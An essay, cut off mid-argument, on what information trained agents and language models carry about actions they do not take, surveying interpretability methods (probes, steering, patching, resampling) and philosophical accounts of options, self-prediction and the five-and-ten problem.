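# How AI agents represent their own options, and whether their reports of choosing are accurate

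## Learned agents, their policies and the tools for looking inside them

A learned agent is a system whose way of acting comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Examples include networks that play chess or Go, and language models connected to software that runs their code or sends their search queries. A language model can also write about having weighed actions it did not take. Researchers study what information a trained network carries about the actions it does not take, and whether a language model's statements about choosing match what happened inside it.

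An agent at a junction with two doors goes left and, when someone asks about it, writes, "I considered both and chose left." Did the agent have two options, or had its weights and input already ruled out the right-hand door in some sense that matters? Did anything inside the network represent that door and what lay behind it? If the network represented both doors, did it compare them, and did the comparison determine the outcome? Is the agent's sentence true? These questions can have different answers. A network could represent both doors without comparing them. It could also write the sentence without any access to its own workings, because it was trained on what people write, and people who pick a door often say they considered both.

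Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that the agent's left turn may result from deliberately considering two paths, from a cached response to a familiar stimulus, or from a local rule such as always taking the first door. An observer sees the same turn in each case, so the turn alone reveals very little about what produced it.

### Policies, and different ways of arriving at one

An agent's policy, usually written π(a | s), is the function that assigns a probability to each action in a given situation. At the junction, the policy might assign 0.73 to left and 0.27 to right. These numbers describe what the agent tends to do, but not how the network computes them.

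A model-based agent chooses by using a model to predict what each action leads to. Suppose the left-hand door opens on the kitchen, where the food is, and the right-hand door opens on the storeroom. The agent works out that going left leads to the food, so it goes left. A model-free agent chooses without working out consequences. It has a cached value for each action, learned from past trials, perhaps 0.8 for left and 0.3 for right, and it takes the action with the higher value.

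Both agents go left, so the difference between them shows only when something changes. If someone moves the food to the storeroom and tells the agents, the model-based agent goes right on its next visit. The model-free agent keeps going left until enough trips without food have lowered the number it stores for going left.

There is also a halfway design, the successor representation. It stores, for each action, how often the agent can expect to visit each later place, and multiplies that by the current reward at each place:

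Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · R(s′)

Here M holds the expected visits (later ones count for less), R the rewards, and Q the resulting value of the action. This agent switches doors as soon as its reward for the storeroom goes up, even though it never simulates the route. But if a builder swaps the corridors, M is out of date and the agent chooses wrongly. Sion concludes that behaviour sensitive to the future does not show that the agent simulated the future when it chose. A large trained network may mix all of these methods, and it need not use the same one at every junction.

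### From a language model's scores to an action

For a language model the policy comes out of a procedure that Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out step by step. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. From the text so far, the network computes a vector h for the last position and multiplies it by a learned matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

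p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

A decoder then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. T is the temperature, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose "left" scores 2, "right" scores 1 and the other tokens have negligible probability. The probabilities of "left" and "right" are 73% and 27% at T = 1, 62% and 38% at T = 2, and 88% and 12% at T = 0.5.

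An action usually takes more than one token. The surrounding software parses a finished piece of text into an action, such as a command to open a particular door, and many different texts parse into the same command. The probability of opening that door is the sum of the probabilities of all those texts. Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of just 20 tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's arithmetic. So a language model has a policy over doors, but researchers can't read it off the network at any one step and have to estimate it by sampling the model's outputs.

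The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so the generator's state, the weights, the text, the decoder and the numerical environment together determine the output. "A 27% chance of going right" describes the agent when the generator's state is unspecified.

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one. At zero, the software picks that token without sampling, so the input determines the action.

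Even at temperature zero, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an example from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the server processed a prompt in a batch of eight identical copies, the output differed from token 58 onward from the output when the prompt was run alone, though batches of 32 and 128 reproduced the original text. This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and the batch size affects that order.

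Running a model in a batch rarely changes which token it ranks highest. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model running alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and in every case the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Rerunning the model alone changed nothing. Over a long text, however, these rare changes add up. Without the training penalty that the paper proposes as a remedy, 53.8% of the generated answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two conditions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across hardware and batch settings with a standard deviation of up to 9% in a low-precision number format, and hardly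 at all in 32-bit arithmetic.

The input therefore fixes the action only for a given way of doing the arithmetic. Rounding is unlikely to change the action of an agent whose scores are 2 and 1. An agent with scores of 1.51 and 1.50 might take one action rather than the other because of which other users' prompts were in its batch, and few people would call that having had a choice.

### Reading and changing what is inside

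Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output, while its weights stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a small network that processes that position's vector on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Researchers can record or overwrite it at any layer.

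A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from an agent's activations. The researcher records activations at many junctions and labels each one with the property, such as whether there is food behind the right-hand door. The researcher then fits the classifier and tests it on junctions it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property.

High accuracy can also mean that the probe is good at learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if the activations preserve the whole input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. To test for this, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorise. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. Two probes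 for labelling parts of speech had almost the same accuracy on the real task but very different selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points.

The control has to match the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes to states from a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. A state's position in that text already predicts a good deal, so one control gives every state at the same position the same random label.

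With two doors, a probe that can detect "left was chosen" can name the other door by elimination, without reading anything about it. Sion ran into a version of this problem. A probe for an unchosen alternative should therefore beat a baseline that receives only the text of the prompt and the action taken. If the probe fails, the result applies only to that probe at that layer, and the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot extract.

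Even when a probe is selective, the network may not use the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Amnesic probing tests whether the network uses the information by deleting the component of the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether behaviour changes. If the deletion removed only that information, a change suggests that the information mattered. The absence of a change is weak evidence that it didn't, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

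In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a vector v to the activations while the network runs, so that h becomes h + αv. Often, v is the average activation over runs that show one behaviour minus the average over runs that show another. If adding the "right minus left" vector makes the agent go right, the vector has a causal influence on the choice, but its meaning is less clear. It might encode the value of the right-hand door, or it might only make the word "right" more likely. Barez and colleagues also warn that steering can disturb several features at once, and that a vector found in one setting may not work in another.

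Activation patching uses values that the network produced itself on a different input. Take two prompts that differ only in which door has the food behind it. Run the first, overwrite the activations at one layer and position with those from the second, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The effect is

s = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M could be the score for "left" minus the score for "right". If M drops from 1 to −1, then s is 2, and that spot carried something on which the choice depended. A lot hangs on the pair of prompts, since the patch carries over whatever else differs between them.

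Resampling tests an agent without examining the network's internals. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) use it in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to study what a system "could have done, but didn't". They cut a generated text at a given token, substitute each of the likely alternatives in turn, let the model continue many times from there, and tally the final answers, weighted by the probability of each continuation. This weighted tally is the outcome distribution at that token. At the junction, it might be 70% left and 30% right before the agent writes anything, and 99% left after it writes "The left door looks promising". The commitment is the point after which the distribution stays concentrated on one option.

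An outcome distribution describes what reruns would do. It doesn't show whether the original run represented the right-hand door. It also depends on the decoder's settings. At temperature zero, with ordinary restarts, every rerun has the same outcome, apart from differences caused by rounding.

### Content, process and guidance

Sion separates three claims that a word like "considered" can cover. Content means that information about an alternative is present in the network. Process means that the network computes with that information, for instance by working out where a path ends. Guidance means that the information affects which action the agent takes. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

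If the agent at the junction has a map in its prompt, its activations by the end of the prompt may well carry the fact that the right-hand door leads to the storeroom, merely because an attention module copied it forward from the map. That fact is then part of the activations' content, but its presence doesn't show that any later layer combined it with the location of the food to work out what would happen if the agent went right.

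Even if some layer does combine them and computes a low value for the right-hand door, the agent might go left only because training gave it a habit of taking whichever door the prompt lists first. In that case, it would still go left however high the computed value was. The network evaluates the alternative, but the result doesn't affect what the agent does, so there is process without guidance. Deliberation, meaning a comparison of options by their consequences or merits that settles which one the agent takes, needs all three.

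The tools test the claims about content and guidance better than the claim about process. To test content, a researcher can change only what lies behind the right-hand door, keep the agent going left, and check whether the output of a well-controlled probe changes too. To test guidance, the researcher can patch in the activations for the right-hand door from a junction where that door has a bigger prize behind it, and see whether the agent now turns right. For process, Sion proposes varying how much search a task demands and looking for matching structured changes inside the network, but even a positive result would only be compatible with a particular mechanism.

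The agent with cached values is still hard to classify. It stores a value of 0.3 for the right-hand door and 0.8 for the left, compares them, and goes left because of the comparison. It therefore has thin content about each option, some process for comparing them, and guidance of its action by the result, but nothing in it describes what is behind either door. Whether it "considered both" depends on how much considering requires.

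## What it means for an agent to have an option

Talk of considering both doors takes for granted that both were open to the agent. A short argument seems to show that only one ever was:

1. The agent's program and its input fix its action.
2. If they fix its action, the agent cannot take any other.
3. An action that the agent cannot take is not one of its options.
4. So the agent only ever has one option, which is the action it takes.

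The same argument applies to people, with the laws of nature in place of the program and the distant past in place of the input. Determinism is the claim that the laws and the past together allow only one future.

For a language model, the first premise holds as long as "input" includes the random number generator's state and the details of the arithmetic. An engineer could make the premise false by replacing the generator with a source of physical randomness, but that wouldn't help the agent much. In *Agential possibilities*, a defence of choice in a deterministic world, List (2023) points out that if a random event in the brain leads someone to drink coffee rather than tea, the person may have no control over which they drink. Similarly, an agent whose action depends on radioactive decay has two possible futures but doesn't select between them.

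Some philosophers deny that free choice requires alternatives. Daniel Dennett cites Martin Luther, who allegedly said of his stand against the Catholic Church that he could do no other. People still regard Luther as having chosen freely. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values. Even if Dennett is right, his example doesn't affect the conclusion about options, because Luther would then have acted freely with only one option.

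Whether an agent whose action is fixed could still do otherwise depends on what we hold fixed. Given this program and this input, the agent cannot go right, but it may be able to if we hold less fixed. The ordinary word "can" varies in the same way. Schwarz (2020) notes in *Objects of Choice* that a pianist with no piano around can play the piano in one sense but not in another. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, describes how philosophers have used this variation to argue that determinism rules out one kind of possibility while free will needs another. But anyone who argues this way has to explain why it is fair to hold less fixed, since the agent didn't pick its weights or its prompt and can't change either when it acts.

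### Replacing the agent's output

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, used machines with no randomness in them to show what "can" might mean. In *I Can, but I Won't*, McCarthy (2000) describes three small machines that send one another numbers at each tick of a clock. The state of machine 2 changes by the rule

a₂(t + 1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2 · s₃(t)

where s₁ and s₃ are the signals from machines 1 and 3. All three machines start in state 0. Machine 1 sends a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every later tick, while machine 3 always sends 0. Machine 2 therefore jumps from 0 to 2, keeps rising, and is never in state 1.

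To test whether a machine can produce a result, McCarthy cuts its output wire and asks whether any sequence of signals, fed in at the cut, would produce it. Machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1, because replacing machine 1's first signal with a 1 would do so, but it won't. Machine 3 can't, because when its wire is cut, machine 1 still sends its 2, and machine 2 goes to state 2 or higher whatever comes in at the cut. There is therefore a clear difference between "can't" and "won't" even though the system is deterministic.

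McCarthy's test holds an agent's surroundings fixed and varies the agent's output. He thinks a robot should use this sense of "can" when it reasons about what to do, because it hasn't computed its output until it finishes reasoning. For each possible action a in situation s, his robot computes the situation Result(a, s) that would follow, and it rejects any action whose result is worse than another it could reach. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) describes this as two stages: a non-deterministic theory generates the choices, and a deterministic mechanism picks one.

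Tomasik describes a robot of this kind that puts a weight of 0.8 on greetings from the experimenter, 0.5 on smiles from a bunny and 0.2 on the noise of a smashed cookie jar. It estimates how much of each it would get from each action. Greeting the experimenter scores 0.95, feeding the bunny 0.6 and breaking the jar 0.45, so it greets the experimenter. The weights and estimates determine this choice in advance, but the robot reaches it only by working out what would happen if it took each action, including breaking the jar.

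Under McCarthy's test, an agent's abilities depend on its position in the world, not on what is inside it. Any machine wired to the same doors could open them. The abilities also depend on where we draw the boundary between the agent and the world. If we draw it at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would do it, but if we draw it at the nerves that lead to the muscles, the person can't, because the limits of the muscles then apply.

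If the cut is just after a language model's decoder, the model can type the password to any account, since some string of tokens is the password. If the cut is further in, where the model has selected the action "type the password" but still has to supply the characters, it can type the password only if it has it. McCarthy doesn't look for a single best place to cut. He thinks one could keep narrowing "can" until an agent can do only what it actually does. He thinks this last notion would be superfluous, but the puzzle relies on it.

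### "Can" as a label in a search

In Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), options are entries in the agent's own planning algorithm. Forward chaining, a simple planning method, first labels the available actions "reachable" without any check, because the search needs somewhere to begin. It then gives the same label to each state it finds a way to reach from something already labeled. At the junction, opening the right-hand door is reachable by default, and the storeroom is reachable because the door leads there. "I could get to the storeroom" then means that the agent would get there by taking certain actions, if it wanted to.

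On this account, an agent can have an option even if it is physically impossible that the agent will take it. A man with no wish to die could step off a cliff, since his planning algorithm labels the step as reachable. It may also be physically impossible that he will step off, because his brain would never select that action. These claims sound contradictory if we mistake the impossibility of his choosing the step for an inability to take it.

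The weak point is the phrase "if it wanted to". Someone with a severe fear of spiders would perhaps touch the spider on the wall if she wanted to, but she may be unable to want to, and then it is doubtful that she can touch it. Schwarz replies in a later paper that phobias, like other fears, make an option very unattractive without removing it. This seems right for many fears, but it doesn't settle whether an agent has an option if it was built so that it could never want to take it.

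Yudkowsky also claims that a decision algorithm can't work by directly outputting the only action it can output, and has to extrapolate the consequences of several actions. This is true of a search, but not of an agent that always takes the first door or one that compares cached values. Such an agent never labels anything as reachable, so it has no options on Yudkowsky's account, though it can open either door by McCarthy's test. Anyone can find the labels in a hand-written planner by reading its code, but nobody writes them into a trained network, so researchers have to look for them in its activations. An agent that worked out its action in advance by reading its own source code would raise a separate difficulty for both accounts.

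### Possibility at the level of the agent

For List, having an option requires more than a label for an action or a conditional ability to do it. *Once more* (2019), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that attacks his view, quotes him as claiming that an agent can do otherwise outright, not merely if it wants something different.

He argues that people can't make sense of human behaviour, such as a taxi driver taking a passenger to the right address, without viewing humans as agents who choose. Such explanations presuppose that the agent has several actions to choose from. He claims that these alternatives don't conflict with physical determinism, because what is possible depends on the level at which one describes the world.

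A small model illustrates the last step. It has two physical states, p₁ and p₂, and a deterministic law by which the agent always goes left from p₁ and right from p₂. Both states realise the same agent-level state A, in which the agent is at the junction, wants food, and has information that there is food behind both doors.

| State held fixed | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| p₁ | left |
| p₂ | right |
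| A | left, right |

An action is possible in the agent-level state A if at least one physical state that realises A leads to it. Each physical state leads to only one action, but A does not determine which door the agent takes, so more than one action is possible at the level of the agent.

A language model's policy has the same structure. Suppose p₁ and p₂ have the same weights, prompt and scores, and differ only in the state of the random number generator. The policy doesn't include that state, so both doors are possible under it.

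One may object that the fork appears only because the description leaves something out. A coin under a cup is already heads up or tails up. The phrase "a coin under a cup" fits both cases, but that doesn't give the coin a second possibility. Similarly, the agent is already in p₁ or p₂, and calling its state A just doesn't specify which. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, argues that List's position doesn't address the traditional problem of free will and that determinism is still a worry.

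List replies that no single level of description settles every question about what is possible. Particle physics has no concept of an agent or a choice, just as it has no concept of unemployment. Whether the agent could have gone right therefore depends on the theory that does have these concepts, and the best theories of human behaviour describe people as having more than one possible action. By that standard the coin is a poor comparison, because grouping heads and tails together explains nothing about coins.

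This reply depends heavily on how one groups the physical states. With a finer grouping, p₁ and p₂ realise different agent-level states, each of which allows only one action. For people, List can appeal to psychology and economics to justify the coarser grouping. No comparable theory exists for language models, and it is unclear whether a slightly higher score for "left" belongs to the agent-level state or to the lower-level detail.

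A fork also isn't enough for a choice. If p₁ and p₂ differ only in the generator's state, the agent goes left by luck. List makes the same complaint about random events in the brain. His account of free will therefore has two more conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts on beliefs and desires, and its intentions must control what it does. In his sense, an intention controls an action if the agent would not have taken the action without that intention, and would have taken it in other similar circumstances with that intention. An agent fails this test if the door it takes depends only on the generator, because none of its intentions vary with the door.

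Firm preferences are harder for List's account to handle. Suppose food is only on the left, the agent wants it, and every physical state that realises this situation leads the agent to go left. Going right is then impossible under the model's rule, even at the agent level. List dislikes alcohol and predictably orders something else in restaurants, yet he maintains that he could choose otherwise. The rule supports his claim only if some physical state with the same agent-level description leads him to order wine.

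He could return to his point that when we explain why someone did one thing rather than another, we treat both as available. But this is better evidence of how people describe agents than of what an agent could have done. Geologists also explain why a river bends left rather than right at a hill, though the river has no options.

### List's test for AI systems

List turns the point about explanation into a test for AI systems, under which a system has alternatives if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an agent that chooses between them. (His first draft required this view to be "explanatorily indispensable", but the August 2025 version requires only good reasons.) A chess computer fails the test because, although we can describe it as choosing the move with the best score, we can also describe it as a function from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. A thermostat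 fails for the same reason. A system could pass if it were so complex that explaining it without agency was unworkable in practice.

McCarthy attributes a little free will to a chess program because it considers alternative moves, but none to a car.

Under List's test, a network might lose its alternatives if researchers learned to explain its actions without mentioning goals, even though nothing in the network had changed. List can avoid this by treating explanations that mention goals as evidence of a real capacity. But then he has to say what the capacity is, which leads back to the rule about physical states and the problem that firm preferences pose for it.

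Neuroscience News reports that Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, tested Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, against Dennett and List's three conditions and found that it meets them all.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List's conditions for free will capture only "functional autonomy", the flexible pursuit of ends that the system can't revise. It argues that free will also requires the ability to revise ultimate goals in light of values, which in turn requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. It adds that a weaker standard would let developers escape blame by claiming that the system decided.

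List has answers to some of these objections. He separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires moral thought, and he holds that a system could choose without experiencing anything. The critique's claim that he denies causal power to higher-level states is also hard to reconcile with his view that free will requires causal control. The two sides disagree less about options than they appear to, because functional autonomy already includes the ability to choose. A critic can therefore accept that current systems have options and still deny that they have free will.

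### When an agent is wrong about what it can do

Decision theory describes how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, and it needs a list of options to rank. Schwarz begins with what the agent can do, by which he means anything that the agent would decide to bring about, and would bring about, if its beliefs or desires changed in some way. A hiker at a junction can turn left or right, because which way she turns depends on what she believes and wants. Someone who falls out of a helicopter can't avoid hitting the ground, because no change in his beliefs or desires would prevent it. This kind of ability is compatible with determinism, and an artificial agent can have it even if engineers can predict its every action from its program and inputs.

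But not everything an agent can do belongs on the list, at least not under every description. Suppose the hiker finds a berry that is in fact a blueberry, though she thinks it may be a poisonous tutsan berry. The expected utility of an option X is

EU(X) = Σ U(O) · Cr(O | X)

where U(O) measures how good the outcome O is and Cr(O | X) is how probable the agent takes O to be, given X. Say she puts the chance of poison at 60%, values a blueberry at 10, poisoning at −100 and walking on at 0. Eating the berry then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−100) = −56, so she should walk on. Eating a blueberry has an expected utility of 10, because that description excludes the poison. If "eat a blueberry" were on the list, she ought to eat the berry, which is absurd given what she believes. So the description of an option must not contain information that the agent lacks.

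Schwarz proposes three conditions on an agent's list of options. Ability requires that the agent can bring about each option on the list. Cover requires that, for anything the agent can bring about, the list includes an option whose choice would lead to it. Maximality excludes redundant options, so "raise a hand" is removed once "raise the left hand" is on the list.

These conditions are hard to meet when an agent is wrong about its abilities. Suppose it believes that it can do A or B, while in fact it can do A or C, and both B and C have a higher expected utility than A. It seems wrong to require the agent to do C, which it doesn't know is available, and just as wrong to require B, which it can't do.

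One response is to treat attempts, rather than completed acts, as the agent's options, since an agent that may fail to open a door can at least try. Schwarz thinks this is on the right track but that agents can be wrong about their attempts too. Attempts are also hard to tell apart. For example, a marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different joint positions and has no description of any of them.

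Schwarz's solution in *The Mystery of Agency* comes from robotics. Schwarz imagines a robot, J, that chooses among motor commands X₁, X₂ and so on, each of which sends a signal down a particular wire. The commands are only labels to the robot, so X₂ doesn't mean "raise the left arm". The robot learns by trial and error that X₂ usually raises the arm, but presses it against a wall if one is in the way. When something blocks the arm, the robot can't raise it but can still choose X₂.

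This also suggests an answer for the agent that is wrong about B. Suppose it has two commands and expects the first to lead to A and the second to B, but the second actually leads to C. It should choose the command it associates with B, and C will result. Schwarz's physician Jill makes a similar mistake. She believes she can give her patient drug A, but someone has secretly put a lethal drug in its packaging. She can't give drug A, but she can give the drug in drug A's packaging, and given her information, she ought to do so.

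The solution fails in a case Schwarz considers, where a demon strikes an agent down just before it can decide to turn left. The tag for turning left is on the list, but the agent can't choose it, which violates Ability. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside as outside the scope of decision theory.

### Four menus

At least four sets of actions could count as a language-model agent's options. The first contains the actions its environment permits, such as going through an unlocked door or down a clear corridor. The second contains the actions its interface has commands for. The third contains the actions to which its policy gives a non-zero probability. The fourth contains the actions the agent represents, meaning that its activations carry information about them as things it might do. Each cell in the table below gives an action, or an attempt at one, that is in the set at the left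 but not in the set at the top.

| | Environment | Interface | Policy | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Environment permits it** | – | A window is open, but there is no command for climbing. | Both doors are unlocked, but at temperature zero the agent always goes left. | There is a third door behind a curtain, and the agent has no information about it. |
| **Interface offers it** | There is a command for the right-hand door, but someone has bolted the door. | – | The decoder keeps only the ten likeliest tokens, and every text for the command starts with a less likely one. | The software accepts a command for the lift, but the prompt doesn't mention it. |
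| **Policy gives it some probability** | The agent sometimes tries the bolted door. | The model sometimes calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the software returns an error. | – | One unlikely token turns "left" into "loft", a room the agent has no information about. |
| **Agent represents it** | The agent plans a route through a corridor that has since flooded. | The agent plans to phone for help, but has no command for phoning. | A planner works out what would follow from stepping off a cliff, and never steps off. | – |

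If we draw the line between the agent and the rest of the system at the agent's commands, McCarthy's test identifies what the interface and the environment together allow. Yudkowsky's labels are part of what the agent represents. Schwarz's motor commands are the interface's menu, and the agent has an internal tag for each command. List's rule gives the policy's menu if the agent-level state leaves out only the generator.

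The policy's menu is usually far too long to be useful. The exponential in softmax is positive for every finite score, so at any temperature above zero every token has some probability, unless the decoder discards it or rounding reduces it to zero. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores 30 points below the top token has at most about one chance in ten trillion of being drawn. Nearly every command the model could spell out is therefore on the menu, along with a great deal of gibberish. At temperature zero the menu shrinks to a single action, and the puzzle's conclusion is true of that menu.

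Yudkowsky distinguishes two senses of "could" by noting that a person could have a heart attack at any time, but not at any time she wanted. Similarly, an AI agent could emit a line of gibberish at any time if the decoder drew enough unlikely tokens in a row, but that doesn't make gibberish something the agent can choose for a reason.

Representing each option is also different from representing the set of them. McCarthy notes that a typical chess program scores its legal moves one at a time. A human player also looks at the whole set, and calls a position "cramped" if it allows few moves that aren't disastrous. McCarthy wanted robots to do the same, so that a robot that found it had too few options could act to have more next time.

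## Whether an agent can predict itself and still treat its options as open

Suppose the agent at the junction has a log showing that it chose the left-hand door on 97 of its last 100 visits. It now has to choose again, and the log supports a prediction that it will go left. If the agent accepts that prediction, can it still treat the right-hand door as an option?

An outsider with the same log can predict the agent without difficulty, so any problem comes from the agent being both predictor and chooser. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two claims. The weak thesis is that an agent can't be certain which option it will take while it is choosing. The strong thesis is that it can't then assign its options any probabilities at all. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the strong thesis, under the slogan that deliberation crowds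 out prediction. They apply it only to the choice an agent is making now, so the agent may still predict what it will do next week.

### The betting arguments

Both philosophers start from a link between probabilities and bets. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell a bet at a price of 90, and the bet pays 200 if it rains, the agent's betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45. On a common view, 0.45 is also the probability the agent assigns to rain.

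Spohn argues that there is nothing for this method to measure when an agent bets on its own action. Suppose going left is worth 10 to the agent and going right is worth 6, and someone offers it bets that pay out if it goes right.

| Prize | Price | Price ÷ prize | Value of betting and going right | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 6 + 5 = 11 | bets and goes right |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 + 1 = 7 | declines and goes left |
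| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 6 + 5 = 11 | bets and goes right |

The agent accepts one bet at a ratio of 0.5, declines another at the same ratio, and accepts a third at 0.95, because only the net gain matters to it. So it has no betting rate for going right and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability of going right either.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues differently. For an agent that prefers left, his argument runs as follows:

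1. If the agent assigns a probability to going left, that probability is its fair betting rate.
2. The agent should accept a bet on going left at any price below the prize, because it can then go left and keep the difference. Its betting rate for left is therefore 1.
3. So the agent is certain that it will go left.
4. An action is available to a deliberating agent only if the agent isn't certain that it won't take it.
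5. So left is the only available option, and the rule "take the best available option" has nothing to exclude.
6. The same would happen in every choice, but a rule of rational choice must sometimes exclude something.
7. So the agent should not assign probabilities to its options.

Levi's claim is weaker than the slogan suggests. He says only that an agent's probabilities for its own choices are of no use in its deliberation, not that having them is contradictory. To evaluate the left-hand door, the agent needs to know how likely it is to find food if it goes left, not how likely it is to go left.

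### Replies to Levi and Spohn

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the first premise. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but his confidence would drop sharply if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because the prize would keep him awake. A bet on going left also interferes, because it gives the agent a new reason to go left. Rabinowicz concludes that in such cases an agent can have probabilities that its betting rates don't reveal.

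Rabinowicz also questions the second premise. An agent with any doubt about whether it will go left should hesitate to pay nearly 5 for a prize of 5, since it would gain almost nothing by going left and lose the whole price by going right. Levi answers that the case rules out this doubt. By hypothesis, the agent can choose to bet and go left, and an agent that is unsure whether it will do what it chooses doesn't control which door it takes. This answer limits the thesis to options the agent is sure it will carry out if it chooses them. When a decoder draws a language model's action at random, the model can't guarantee that it will go left, so Levi's argument doesn't apply unless we treat the model's attempts, rather than the doors, as its options.

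In Levi's fourth premise, an "available" action could be one the agent is able to take, or one its beliefs don't rule out. Hájek points out that a diner who is certain they will order red wine can still order white. In the first sense, an agent certain it will go left still has the right-hand door available, and the rule still excludes that door. In the second sense, the rule may have nothing left to exclude, but only because the agent has already used the rule to reach a decision.

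Levi also holds that an agent with these probabilities must be certain that it will choose rationally. Hájek replies that a rational agent can doubt its own rationality, and that an agent without such doubts would still have to work out which choice is rational. Similarly, someone with a reliable calculator can be certain that it will display the correct answer before knowing what the answer is.

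Hájek adds that banning these probabilities has odd results. In one case, someone is choosing between job offers from two universities when one dean raises the salary by $10,000. She would naturally think at once that she is more likely to take that job, though she hasn't finished deliberating. In another, someone who knows a great deal about an agent's options and habits predicts what the agent will do, then discovers that she is that agent. It would be strange if this discovery made her lose her prediction. The ban also rules out some probabilities about what other people will do. If Hájek is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq, the ban stops him from assigning a probability to her worrying too.

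In some theories, an agent deliberates by revising predictions about itself. Hájek describes one by Brian Skyrms, in which an undecided agent starts with a probability for each option, say 50% for each of two doors. If the left door is worth 10 and the right door 6, the expected value of its undecided state is 8. The agent raises the probability of the left door, because it is worth more than 8, and repeats the calculation until that probability is close to 1. The probabilities show how far the agent has got in deciding and aren't evidence about which door is better.

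The decision theorist James Joyce also lets agents have beliefs about what they are about to do. He thinks an agent's own decision outweighs any other evidence about its action, and that while deliberating, the agent may ignore evidence of what it is likely to do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words, because Joyce counts intentions as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't. They also compare deciding with answering "Do you believe it is raining?" People answer by considering the weather, not by examining their own minds. Similarly, someone who has to say what she will do next considers what to do.

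Liu and Price also imagine an agent whose phone assistant keeps probabilities for everything the agent might do. If the assistant counts as part of the agent, the agent has probabilities for its present options; otherwise, it may not. The same is true of an AI agent whose log is stored in a separate database.

The agent at the junction can accept the 97% prediction and still treat the right-hand door as open, provided "open" means that it could go right and would do so if it judged that better. But it shouldn't treat the prediction as a reason to go left. Predictions about its later actions can be reasons, however. If it expects to turn back halfway down the right-hand corridor, that is a reason to go left now. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) rejects a blanket ban on using self-prediction in deliberation, but argues that the standards for an ideal agent still partly apply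 to one that will fall short of them.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can read its own source code might be able to prove which of two actions it will take, and so rule out the other. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how such reasoning can lead an agent to take the worse action.

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money. The agent is a program A, and its universe is a program U that returns whatever amount A takes. The agent has the code of both. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

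(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, since the $5 bill is worth less. But let P be the sentence

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)

The trouble then arises as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. A long enough search finds it, and because 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
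2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. In standard logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, by applying the first three steps to its own code.
5. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□P → P) → □P.
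6. So there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

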